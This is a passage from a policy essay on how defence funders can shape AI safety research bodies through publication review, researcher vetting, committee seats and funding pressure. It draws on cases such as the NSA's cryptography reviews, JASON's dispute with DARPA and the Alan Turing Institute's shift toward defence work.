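The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* makes a similar distinction between review and approval. At Louisville, a sponsor's right to comment, ask for the removal of its own confidential information, or delay publication briefly (typically for no more than 90 days) doesn't count as a power of approval. If a sensitive project later becomes classified, the university considers that grounds to terminate the contract.

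### Leonard Adleman and the NSA

The fear that military money will bring secrecy has an early precedent in cryptography. In 1980, Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, was renewing a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had an informal arrangement to review cryptography proposals that NSF received.

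Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* reports that the NSF told Adleman it couldn't fund part of his work for "national security reasons". Soon afterwards the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, phoned Adleman and offered to pay for it. The obvious worry was that the NSA might classify whatever it funded.

Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, a case study for the National Academy of Sciences, reports that NSF approved Adleman's proposal in December 1980 on the condition that he report any results that might require classification and withhold them for up to 60 days while officials decided. MIT objected to this wording when its researcher Ronald Rivest, another of the RSA inventors, was seeking a grant. The university already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment,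 so it considered a formal duty unnecessary. After some negotiation, NSF changed the wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

A voluntary review scheme for the whole field followed, though it grew out of a wider dispute that predated the Adleman grant. In 1977 an NSA employee, apparently acting on his own, warned a professional society that papers at its conference might violate arms export law. The Patent Office then put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and lifted it after protests. In 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group, which included Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review. Under the voluntary scheme, the NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. Authors could ignore the agency's advice or ask for a second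 opinion from a committee of five, with three members appointed by the president's science adviser.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found national security implications in two, both of which the parties settled to everyone's satisfaction. These figures suggest the scheme did little harm, but they can't include any papers that researchers decided not to write. According to Landau, NSF's own advisers had called the scheme "unnecessary, unprecedented" and likely to damage research. Davida, the only member of the study group who dissented, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA was also dissatisfied, but because a major breakthrough could still get past it and be published.

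The scheme would be hard to copy for AI. Wallerstein pointed out that cryptography at the time had only a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, and that the NSA had the expertise to judge them. AI safety research is now a much larger field than cryptography was then, and an official who manages contracts may not be able to tell a dangerous result from an embarrassing one.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the limits of trust

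The other precedent involves a technical standard rather than a grant. NIST, which now houses CAISI, published the standard in 2006. It included four methods of generating pseudorandom numbers, which computers use to make encryption keys. Anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. The NSA had contributed one of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, and the two fixed values that the method used, P and Q. Someone who chose P and Q could give them a secret mathematical relationship and use it to predict the generator's output.

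Cryptographers noticed this possible trapdoor in 2005, before NIST published the standard. In 2006 researchers also showed that the output was statistically biased, which should have disqualified the method. Discarding some of the output would have removed the bias and also made the trapdoor impractical to use. The NSA maintained that no fix was necessary, and NIST accepted this. NIST's staff thought a trapdoor unlikely, and the defence department was already using the method.

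In September 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden described an NSA programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption systems. Within days NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it withdrew its support in April 2014, according to FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014).

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), from NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, presents the results of an outside review by seven experts, including Rivest, whose proposal the NSA had objected to in 1980. Another of the seven, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, considered it highly likely that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but believed that NIST had acted in good faith. In his account, NIST had no specialists in the relevant mathematics on staff, so it deferred to an agency that had far more expertise and an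 interest in reading other people's messages. He thought NIST should have asked whether to include a method that could have a trapdoor, rather than whether there was one.

The committee advised that NIST may consult the NSA but must be able to assess the agency's advice and reject it when necessary. It recommended that NIST hire more specialists, involve outside experts and document its decisions openly. US law requires NIST to consult the NSA on such standards, and the committee wanted NIST to request changes wherever this requirement hindered independent work.

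The review also brought up an older agreement that resembled prepublication review. From 1989, a joint working group of NIST and the NSA had to check NIST's security techniques for federal computers before NIST made them public. If the agencies couldn't agree within 60 days, either could take the matter to the secretaries of defence and commerce, who could pass it to the president. NIST could do nothing until the dispute was resolved. Adleman's grant capped his wait at 60 days, but this agreement set no time limit on the escalation that could follow. Felten thought that any effective NSA veto would have been inappropriate. A revised agreement in 2010 kept the joint review but dropped the escalation rule.

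NIST could still benefit from working with the NSA. In the 1970s the NSA made unexplained changes to an earlier encryption standard, and many people suspected sabotage. Years later, academic researchers discovered the attack that those changes protected against. But the NSA had also weakened the same standard by pushing for a shorter key. NIST needed its own experts to judge the NSA's advice.

There is no evidence that defence agencies have altered CAISSI's findings, and NIST's duty to consult the NSA concerns security standards rather than AI tests. But CAISSI might find it harder to recover from a mistake like Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers could find the problems in Dual_EC_DRBG because they could study the method itself, which outsiders often can't do with an AI evaluation.

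### Delay or suppression?

Some findings really should wait. If a safety body discovers a way to make a widely used model give away private data, immediate publication would help attackers until the developer had fixed it. Security researchers commonly tell the developer first and publish after an agreed period. A defence funder that asks for the same courtesy isn't suppressing anything. (Biologists faced a harder version of this problem with two influenza papers in 2011 and 2012.)

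Knowing who decides on a delay, how long it lasts, and what reason they give helps distinguish a reasonable delay from suppression. The arrangements above differ a good deal on all three.

| Arrangement | Who decides | For how long | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon's sponsor review | The sponsor, within the university's limits | 30 days | Removing proprietary information that the sponsor supplied |
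| NSF's condition on Adleman's grant | Officials with authority to classify | Up to 60 days, unless they classify the results | Classification |
| Voluntary NSA review | The author, after hearing the NSA's advice | No fixed period | National security, with reasons where feasible |
| The DFARS clause | The contracting officer | No limit | None required |
| The 1989 NIST–NSA agreement | Both agencies, then their superiors | Until someone resolves the dispute | Consistency with national security |

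The DFARS clause does worst on this test, even though it applies only to unclassified information. A research team couldn't point to anything in the clause to show that a refusal was improper, or even that an answer was late. An officer may still use it sensibly, and many requests may go through without trouble.

A paper about a model's flaws can embarrass the office that bought the model, so an official from that office is a poor judge of whether the paper is too dangerous to publish. Someone outside the programme would be better, as with the appeal committee for cryptography papers. A time limit protects the researchers only if they can publish without further permission once it expires. The ground for withholding a paper should be one that a third party could check, such as whether a developer has fixed a weakness. A claim that publication would harm "the mission" is hard for an outsider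 to evaluate.

A contract could satisfy all of this and still let the funder delay publication indefinitely. Suppose a non-profit agrees to keep a weakness secret until the developer fixes it, and only the funder may contact the developer. If the funder would rather exploit the weakness, it can choose not to tell the developer, and the non-profit would have to keep waiting for a fix. To prevent this, the non-profit would need the right to contact the developer directly and a date after which it could publish even without a fix.

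A fixed publication date won't suit every case. A flaw in a deployed weapons system might take years to repair, and publishing the details in the meantime could get people killed. Classification is the proper way to withhold such details under NSDD-189, because it requires a formal decision by an authorized official. The safety body might still be able to disclose that it had tested a system and was withholding a result, so that nobody took its silence as approval.

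## What happens when the funder helps choose staff and fills steering committee seats?

The hypothetical agency also asked for a say in hiring and two seats on the non-profit's steering committee, which picks the projects. Both requests would give it influence over which findings the non-profit produces, since that depends largely on who the researchers are and which projects the committee picks, long before there is a draft to review. Neither would let the agency alter a finding.

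### How a funder can affect who does the work

A defence funder can usually influence who is hired without naming the person it wants, by setting a requirement that only some candidates meet. Such requirements also affect who can talk about the work later.

A security clearance is the most demanding of these conditions. The government decides who gets one, so a non-profit that needs cleared staff gives up some control over hiring. The cleared researchers know the most about the system they tested but are the least free to discuss it. Their colleagues without clearance can criticise the system in public, but an official can fairly reply that they haven't seen the evidence.

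People excluded by nationality limits, such as the one AI Forge places on project leaders, can speak freely about the programme but have little first-hand knowledge of it.

A funder with the right to approve key personnel can reject individuals, and sometimes have them removed later. These decisions can be hard to challenge if the funder doesn't have to give a reason. A researcher who has publicly criticised the agency's weapons programmes might wonder whether that will count against them, and might avoid speaking out again even if it never has.

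Secondees are staff whom the funder employs and lends to the safety body. Accepting them doesn't exclude anyone else from working there, and they may be the only people there who have seen the model in military use. But their promotions depend on the funder, and colleagues may speak less freely about the funder's programmes in front of them. A secondee who disagrees with the funder would also probably need its permission to say so in public.

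Vetting of foreign ties covers who has paid a researcher, where they have held posts and whom they have written papers with. It can affect behaviour years before researchers apply for funding, because a young researcher who hopes to win defence grants has a reason to choose co-authors carefully.

In the United States, these conditions affect a large share of the people who could do the work. According to National Science Board figures quoted by the Association of American Universities (AAU), 57% of doctoral-level computer and mathematical scientists working in the country in 2023 were born abroad. That group includes more than AI researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers AI specifically, using a sample of researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of those working at American institutions in 2019, 31% had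 taken their first degree in the United States and 27% in China.

Neither figure measures how many people a nationality rule would exclude, since many of these researchers have become citizens or permanent residents. The effect is probably greatest on junior staff. People on temporary visas earned 58% of American doctorates in computer and information sciences in 2024, compared with 37% for citizens and permanent residents, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. If a safety group wanted to hire only new graduates who could lead an AI Forge project, it would be choosing from well under half of new graduates in the field.

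### How the Pentagon vets foreign ties

The Pentagon reviews the foreign ties of researchers whose fundamental research it funds. The current rules are in a decision matrix that the Department of War (2026), as the defence department now calls itself, gives its funding offices. The matrix applies to "covered individuals", the people a university designates as essential to the project, such as the principal investigator.

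The four factors in the matrix are foreign talent recruitment programmes, funding sources, patents, and links to organisations on official lists. For each factor, the reviewer looks for signs of a problem, mostly within the past five years. Depending on the result, the project needs no action, it needs "mitigation" to reduce the risk, or the law or department policy prohibits the award.

Suppose a professor in Ohio wants defence money to study how models deceive their users. Three years ago she co-wrote a paper with someone at a Chinese university that is on one of the lists. Under the matrix, the department can't refuse her for the paper alone, but it must require mitigation, which varies by case. If she proposes to work with the same university on the new project, the award is prohibited unless a senior official grants a waiver, which the law allows in some cases.

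The 2025 matrix used four lists, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, and the 2026 version uses thirteen. They include lists of Chinese military companies, people under financial sanctions and firms linked to forced labour. A university could therefore clear a partnership one year and have to explain it the next, even though the partnership had not changed.

DARPA's procedure gives applicants some protection. In a memo signed in December 2023, which used an older five-level scale, DARPA (2025) keeps the security review separate from the scientific one and does it only after a programme manager has recommended a proposal for funding. The university then gets a chance to address the risk. If DARPA still refuses, the university can take the case to the under secretary for research and engineering. Only DARPA's director or deputy director may accept a risk without mitigation.

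According to the memo, reviewers also don't collect nationality or consider it in their assessment. This is compatible with AI Forge's rules, because the programme imposes its nationality limits separately. But a researcher who has to upload identity documents for one DARPA process may not be much reassured that another doesn't require them.

The right to challenge a funder's decision belongs mainly to the university. GAO's *Research Security* (2026), an audit of five research funders, notes that agencies may remove key personnel from a project to reduce risk. Universities and civil society groups told the auditors that an institution may put its relationship with the funder ahead of defending the researcher. If the university replaces one professor, it keeps the grant, while an appeal could take time and lose the funder's goodwill.

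The same GAO audit looked for five safeguards against discrimination in the reviews. The Pentagon had fully adopted several levels of review and partly adopted transparent procedures and staff training. It didn't collect demographic data or show that its leaders were committed to non-discrimination. None of the five agencies had tested whether its safeguards worked.

That isn't evidence that the Pentagon discriminates. The best data come from the National Institutes of Health, the medical research funder. Of the 657 allegations of improper foreign influence there, 570 involved China. Asian researchers faced a larger share of the allegations than other groups, but GAO found no statistically significant difference between races in the proportion of cases that turned out to be serious. Nobody can run the same check on the Pentagon's reviews until the Pentagon collects the data.

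### From two overseers to automated vetting

For years, the main weakness of the Pentagon's vetting was that too few people did it. The department's inspector general completed a classified evaluation in May 2025, listed as *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research*. A redacted copy later became public. According to Navy Times (2026), the inspector general found that a staff of two was too small to oversee more than 27,000 academic research awards.

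About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled also lacked documents that can reveal a problematic relationship. The Air Force and DARPA admitted that they hadn't made a required annual check for researchers in banned recruitment programmes. So a strict condition may have had little effect in practice, at least on researchers whom nobody checked.

In a January 2026 press release, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the Pentagon promised a shared database of risk reviews, more spot checks, and automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable". Navy Times reported that computers would now screen academics, including AI experts. But the press release commits the department only to identifying and developing the automated tools, so it is unclear how much screening they do yet.

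Supporters of tighter checks can point to a congressional investigation. The House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026) refers to about 1,400 papers, published over two years, from Pentagon-funded research that involved Chinese partners. More than 700 involved organisations tied to China's defence research and industry. These counts give the Pentagon good reason to look more closely, but they don't show that any particular paper helped the Chinese military, which could read the published papers anyway.

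The committee's staff used AI tools for part of the work, and Navy Times described two of the resulting errors. The committee's report credited a Wuhan laboratory with sponsoring nine essays, but the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. The report also treated a Chinese author's paper as Pentagon-funded because the paper cited work the Pentagon had funded. A careful human reader would probably have caught both mistakes, but human investigators have made similar ones. Under the China Initiative, a prosecution drive during President Trump's first term, officials charged dozens of scientists of Chinese descent and later dropped nearly all the charges.

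David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that vets people for security clearances, supports automated tools as an aid to human analysts, because a few people can't sort through so many records. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who wants stricter safeguards, would use the tools to match names against lists but have people check the results. Both approaches need enough staff to check what the software flags. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 27,000 awards, staff would have 270 innocent cases to review in addition to the real ones.

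Researchers also can't find out exactly what counts against them. The Pentagon told Navy Times that it doesn't disclose its criteria or how it weighs them, regardless of whether a person or a machine makes the assessment. It has published its decision matrix, so it presumably meant the finer details. Secrecy makes the system harder to cheat, but it also encourages cautious researchers to avoid more contacts than the rules require. For AI safety, this could mean fewer joint papers with Chinese researchers who worry about the same failures.

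Some talent may already be staying away. Navy Times cites a tally by *The Economist* in which the share of Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors who were still in China rose from about 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025. Vetting can't be the whole explanation, since Sheehan and Zhuang mention not only visa trouble and a sense of suspicion but also the growing attraction of Chinese companies and universities. They found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025, so suspicion hasn't driven out most who had already settled.

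Vetting can also extend beyond the projects a defence funder pays for. In August 2026 the Pentagon ordered 30 academic institutions to audit their ties to certain foreign organisations by the end of the month or risk their eligibility for future federal research money, according to Military Times (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the universities also had to end any problematic arrangements they found. The Pentagon didn't name the institutions. Under such an order, a safety group that takes no defence money could still lose a Chinese partner because other departments at its university want to keep their defence money.

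### JASON and DARPA's three candidates

A defence funder once tried to choose the members of an independent scientific body outright. JASON is a group of academic scientists that has advised the US government since around 1960. In 2002 it had 40 to 50 members, who met for six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, to work on problems from DARPA and other agencies. The government paid for the work, but JASON had always selected its own members.

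Late in 2001 DARPA insisted that JASON admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer. The members decided that the candidates didn't meet the group's standards and refused. DARPA then cancelled its $1.5 million contract, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002).

DARPA said publicly that JASON had too many physicists and couldn't adjust its priorities after the cold war. Roy Schwitters, a physicist and JASON member, called this "nonsense", because JASON had been bringing in biologists, chemists, computer scientists and engineers for years. Several members believed that DARPA wanted some control over the group's agenda. DARPA wouldn't discuss the membership dispute, so its motive remains uncertain. A group that picks its own successors can become closed to outsiders without noticing, and DARPA may have sincerely thought that JASON needed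 people from the technology industry.

The objection was to DARPA choosing members of JASON, even though three newcomers could never have outvoted the others. In a letter reprinted in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), Congressman Rush Holt argued that JASON's members were free of any obligation to the Defense Department because the group chose its own members. If DARPA could place three members once, existing members would also know that it could do so again.

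The threat put more than $1.5 million at risk. JASON expected an annual budget of about $3.5 million, and much of the rest came from other agencies through its defence contract. Without a contract, JASON would have struggled to receive money even from funders that had no dispute with it.

DARPA ended its relationship with JASON without getting any of its candidates admitted as members. In June 2002, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Essentially Annihilated*, JASON signed a contract with a new sponsor, the defence research and engineering directorate, which oversees DARPA. JASON's chair, Steven Koonin, had expected slightly less money than before but was satisfied that the membership would remain intact.

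The Pentagon tried to drop JASON again in 2019, though membership doesn't seem to have been the issue this time. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (2019), by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), described the decision as part of a wider trend of agencies cutting back on independent advice, and noted that the Navy had recently closed its own research advisory committee.

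The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, then provided $5 million for eight months of work on three studies, as ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019) reported. It later extended the arrangement for up to a year. Members of Congress from both parties objected to the Pentagon's decision, and in December 2019 Congress directed the department to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Pentagon then requested no money for JASON in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million, according to a later FAS article.

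JASON still operates, with about 70 members. The non-profit MITRE Corporation has handled its contracts, travel and security under an agreement that was due to expire on 27 August 2026. In May the Pentagon began looking for a successor, according to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, a copy of the official notice. The Pentagon planned to consider only research centres with close ties to government, saying the work had to be unbiased. It isn't clear who has managed the group since August.

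JASON's survival owed a lot to advantages that most AI safety bodies lack: several government customers, distinguished members and supporters in Congress. By 2017 it had more requests for studies than it could accept, according to *JASON past present and future* (2017). Congress probably wouldn't pass a law to help a non-profit with 20 staff that had refused a funder's candidate.

Choosing its own members hasn't given JASON control over its reports either. Half to three-quarters of its studies were classified in 2017. The Department of Agriculture refused to release an unclassified report on crop production that it had sponsored, FAS reported, because it considered the report part of its internal deliberations. The summary of a 2026 study on ageing nuclear weapons, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), bears the label "unclassified", but its cover restricts distribution to the NNSA and its contractors.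 (The summary has since become public anyway.)

### What a seat on the committee is worth

A seat on a steering committee can come with four different powers, and an offer may include some of them without the others:

- **A vote** counts towards each decision, such as which projects to fund.
- **A veto** stops a decision even if everyone else supports it. An agency with a veto couldn't force the non-profit to take on a project, but it could prevent a test of the model it plans to buy.
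- **Agenda-setting** determines what the committee gets to vote on. If the funder's member draws up the shortlist, the others may never see the proposal they would have preferred.
- **Access to papers** lets the holder read proposals, early results, budgets and perhaps job applications. An observer with no vote may have this power in full, and could use it to get around a carefully negotiated limit on prepublication review.

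Of the four, only the voting power is easy to calculate. Suppose the non-profit's committee has seven seats and decides by simple majority, so a proposal needs four votes. The agency fills two seats, and its members always vote together. The other five members can each vote yes or no, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. The agency is decisive whenever its two votes change the result.

| Yes votes among the other five | Number of combinations | Result if the agency votes yes | Result if the agency votes no |
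|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 | 5 | Fails | Fails |
| 2 | 10 | Passes | Fails |
| 3 | 10 | Passes | Fails |
| 4 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
| 5 | 1 | Passes | Passes |

The agency decides the outcome when two or three of the other members vote in favour, which happens in 20 of the 32 possible combinations of their votes, or 62.5%.

Each of the five independent members also faces 32 combinations of other votes, because the agency's two members always vote together and so count as one choice alongside the four other independents. An independent member is decisive only when exactly three of the other votes are in favour. This happens in four ways when the agency votes yes with one of the four other independents, and in four more when the agency votes no and three of the four vote yes. Each independent member is therefore decisive in 8 of the 32 combinations, or 25%.

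With twice as many votes as an independent member, the agency is therefore decisive two and a half times as often. The independents also lose something. If all seven members voted separately, each would be decisive in 20 of 64 combinations, or about 31%. (These counts are the author's own arithmetic. They follow a standard method for measuring voting power, known as the Banzhaf index.)

The calculation treats every combination of votes as equally likely. Real committees agree on most things, and the agency's votes make no difference on an obviously good project. Two of the seven seats give the agency considerable influence over close decisions but not control, because it loses if four of the five independents oppose it.

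Requiring a larger majority doesn't necessarily protect the independents. If a proposal needed six of the seven votes, the agency would gain a veto, because nothing could pass without its support, even though it would be decisive in only 6 of the 32 combinations.

Deference changes the numbers more than the voting rule does. Suppose one independent member always follows the agency, perhaps because she hopes for a job there or assumes it knows more about security. The agency then effectively has three votes and is decisive in 14 of the 16 possible combinations of the other four members' votes, or 87.5%. If a second member also follows it, the agency has a majority, which a contract limiting it to two seats can't prevent.

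Counting votes also doesn't show who controls the budget. A committee that can outvote the agency five to two may still drop a proposal when the agency's representatives look unhappy, if the non-profit couldn't easily replace the agency's money. But an agency that badly needs the non-profit's tests may also be reluctant to press its point.

Outsiders can't do the same count for AI Forge's Governing Council without knowing its voting rules.

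### Japan's programme officers

A funder can also take part in running the research without a committee seat. In 2015 Japan's defence ministry opened a research fund for universities, institutes and companies. The ministry's procurement agency manages the fund and assigns its own programme officers to follow each project's progress.

In March 2017 the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, objected to this arrangement in its *Statement on Research for Military Security*. The Council considered it a marked government intervention because the agency's own staff, rather than outside experts, managed the progress of the research. It asked universities to set up their own reviews of whether applications were appropriate. The agency has promised not to restrict publication of the results.

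The Council's concern was reasonable, but its objection to what the arrangement allowed doesn't prove that an officer had redirected a project. A programme officer may do no more than read reports and check spending. But one who talks to a team every month can make suggestions that the team finds hard to ignore, and these may leave less of a record than a committee vote.

### Why a funder might deserve a place

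Defence officials have knowledge that a safety body needs. For example, a team could spend six months testing a planning model with a good connection and complete data, when soldiers will mostly have neither. A committee member from the funding agency could point this out at the first meeting. Military experience could also help the committee judge which failures would be annoying and which could kill someone.

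Funders also have a duty to look after public money. The inspector general criticised the Pentagon for overseeing its academic awards too little, and wanting to respect the researchers' independence would have been a weak defence. If a non-profit spends $3 million of taxpayers' money, it is fair to ask what it bought and whether the team is competent to do the work.

Officials who have helped to choose a test may also find it harder to dismiss an unfavourable result as the work of people who don't understand the military. If so, a safety body that keeps its funder at a distance could protect the independence of its findings but still have them ignored. This is plausible, though nothing in the history of JASON or the Japanese fund tests it directly.

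These are good reasons to let officials advise the committee and inspect the accounts, but weaker reasons to give them votes. An officer can explain battlefield conditions without deciding which projects get funded, and an auditor doesn't need to help hire the staff. JASON chose its own members, even though it worked for decades on problems its sponsors brought to it and its members held the clearances that work required. Giving the funder a vote is most useful when the committee keeps choosing irrelevant tests and won't take advice, but it does the most harm when the committee has to decide whether to test something the funder has already decided to buy.

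## How does a funder use the threat of withdrawing money?

A threat to withdraw money works best on an organisation that couldn't survive the loss. Exit capacity is hard to judge from the size of a budget alone, but a rule of thumb gives a rough answer. (The rule is the author's own and isn't an established standard.)

Let *s* be the funder's share of the body's budget, *T* the number of months it would take to replace that money, and *r* the body's reserves, measured in months of total spending. The body can afford to refuse the funder when:

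*s* × *T* ≤ *r*

For each month without the funder, the body must cover the funder's share of that month's spending from its reserves until new money arrives. If the funder provides 40% of the budget and replacing it takes 12 months, the body needs reserves worth 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 months of spending. If the funder provides 20%, it needs 2.4 months. A body with three months of reserves can therefore refuse the second funder but not the first.

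The hypothetical agency's $3 million would be a quarter of a $12 million budget. With three months of reserves and a year to find new money, the non-profit could just afford to refuse, but it would have no reserves left at the end of the year. A non-profit with a $30 million budget would use only 1.2 months of reserves to cover the same loss.

The rule is pessimistic in assuming that all the new money arrives at the end of the year. If it arrived evenly over the year, the gap would be half as large. With six months' notice, the body could also start looking while the old money is still coming in, so the 40% funder's departure would use up 2.4 months of reserves instead of 4.8.

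In other ways the rule is too optimistic. Some of the reserves may be money that donors gave for a particular project, which the body can't spend on anything else. *T* can also grow once a dispute becomes public, since other funders may not want to get involved in a quarrel with a government. Staff who have other offers may leave when they hear of the threat, before the funder withdraws any money.

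### The Alan Turing Institute and its money

The best-documented recent example involves the Alan Turing Institute, a charity that serves as Britain's national institute for AI and data science. In 2025 a minister tied its future funding to a change of direction, and the institute responded, both in writing. According to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*, the institute's research has concentrated on the environment, health and national security, with more attention lately to responsible AI and ethics, so it isn't chiefly an AI safety body.

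Press accounts differ on how much money was at stake. Technology Magazine's *Alan Turing Institute Faces Backlash Over Defence AI Push* puts the institute's government funding at £100 million a year. That can't be right, because the institute's total income was about £45 million in the year to March 2024. According to the institute's accounts, as reported in Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025), the £100 million is core funding over five years, an average of £20 million a year. The money comes from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a civilian funder.

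The institute had many critics before the minister intervened. In 2024 a panel of independent experts reviewed its first five years for EPSRC. The institute's reply, in EPSRC's report (2024), quotes the panel's praise for its "high-quality and impactful research". But the panel also called its governance a "hindrance" and thought that some programmes duplicated work done elsewhere, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute governance ‘not fit for purpose’* (2024). Financial oversight was too weak to show how the institute spent all its public money. The panel still recommended five more years of funding.

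These reported criticisms were about how the institute's leaders ran it and whether it added enough to what universities already did. None of them was that it did too little defence research.

At the end of 2024, 93 staff also signed a letter saying they lacked confidence in the leadership. In April 2025 the chief scientist, Mark Girolami, said that the institute would continue only 22 of its 104 projects. So a large restructuring was already under way when the government asked for a different one.

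### July 2025: the minister's letter

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair, Doug Gurr, in July 2025. *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence* (Villegas, 2025) quotes the main passages. Kyle wanted the institute to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities", the last meaning AI that Britain controls itself. He also wanted an executive team with the right background to lead the change.

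Kyle acknowledged that the institute was independent, but argued that it had to deliver value for citizens because it relied on public money. He wrote that it "should continue to receive the funding needed" to carry out its reforms. He said its longer-term funding could be reviewed the following year, and made further government investment depend on "delivery of the vision" in his letter.

Kyle promised to maintain the institute's research funding from defence and national security at its current level for three years, place more defence and security staff inside the institute, and supply it with new research problems. The institute could therefore count on defence income for longer than on general funding, which gave its managers a financial reason to move in the direction he wanted even without a threat.

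A civilian minister applied the pressure, and a civilian research council provided the core grant. Turning down every defence contract would not protect an AI safety body from this kind of pressure, because the government could apply it through an ordinary science grant.

Kyle also wrote in the letter that the reforms "should lead to reduced dependency" on government funding from 2026–27, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute* (2025). A minister who only wanted control would have little reason to ask for this. But a director could read it as a polite warning that the institute would get less money whatever it did.

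### August 2025: the reply and the complaint

Gurr and Jean Innes, the chief executive, published their reply on 15 August. They agreed to "step up" the defence work and build closer relationships with the defence and security communities "at executive and board level", according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025). They also planned to continue work on health and the environment where it supported the government's missions and the interests of private and philanthropic funders.

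They didn't accept everything. In a letter to staff reported in the BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus*, Gurr wrote that defence shouldn't be the "sole focus". He had already set up a senior working group of government officials and institute staff. The published accounts don't describe the group's powers, so it may have been anything from a discussion forum to a de facto steering committee.

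That same week, anonymous staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the leadership of misusing public funds, overseeing a "toxic internal culture" and failing to fulfil the charity's mission, according to the BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse*. They also claimed that the £100 million grant was at risk and that the institute could collapse without it.

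These remain allegations. Gurr and Innes didn't respond directly to the claims about the culture, but wrote that they were committed to honesty and openness. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the umbrella body that includes EPSRC, had received an earlier complaint and passed it to the institute to handle. The institute said that an independent investigation of that complaint had found no concerns. By early September the Charity Commission had taken the concerns seriously enough to open a regulatory compliance case, which doesn't mean that it upheld them.

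Staff also alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, but the quoted passages support a milder description. Kyle linked future investment to his demands and mentioned a review, but he also promised money for the reforms and doesn't appear to have threatened to cancel the existing grant. In November a government minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that the letter was "proposing a set of changes", though a manager planning next year's budget probably saw little difference between that and a threat. Her written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), responded to a question about how the government would keep the new cyber-defence programme from affecting money for other AI research, but she gave no assurance that it would.

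### September 2025 to November 2026: new leaders and a narrower mission

Innes announced her resignation on 4 September, about two months after Kyle asked for new leadership. She said the transformation she had overseen was concluding and it was the right time for someone else. Kyle left the technology department in a reshuffle that month, but the pressure on the institute continued under his successor, Liz Kendall.

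The institute's board then commissioned Blythe Crawford, a former air commodore in the Royal Air Force, to advise on how it could support the government's ambitions in defence, national security and intelligence. His recommendations were due in November. In October the institute announced a mission to protect energy, transport and other critical infrastructure from cyber attacks. It had also closed, completed or spun out 78 projects that didn't fit its new direction, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. But it continued civilian research, including work on weather forecasting and on digital models of the heart for the health service (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*).

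The next demand, in April 2026, went further. UKRI published the results of a midterm review, which it described as independent. The reviewers recognised scientific excellence but concluded that strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". According to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, they recommended "a clear, single purpose mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core". About eight months earlier, Gurr had told staff that defence shouldn't be the sole focus.

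Some of the other recommendations could strengthen the institute's independence. The reviewers wanted it to bring back external scientific advice and scrutiny, and to set its priorities more openly. They also wanted key stakeholders represented on the board. UKRI's summary doesn't specify which ones, and seats for universities and patient groups would have a very different effect from seats for the defence ministry.

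By then, both leaders who had answered Kyle had left or were leaving. Gurr had just left to chair the competition regulator, and George Williamson was to take over as chief executive in May, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. UKRI gave Williamson until September 2026 to develop a plan and measures of success, and would then have both assessed independently.

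The institute doesn't appear to have published that plan, but Williamson described his priorities to the Guardian in October. UA.News' *ATI head Williamson urges Britain to develop its own AI* reports that the main ones were national resilience and reducing Britain's dependence on AI systems that foreign governments or companies could switch off. He still wanted to work on weather forecasting and agriculture, and argued that climate problems are part of national security. A broad definition of security could therefore let the institute keep some of its civilian research under the new mission.

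On 30 November reviewers found that the Alan Turing Institute was making "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026). So the institute seems to have kept its funders' support, at least for now.

### How much did the letter change?

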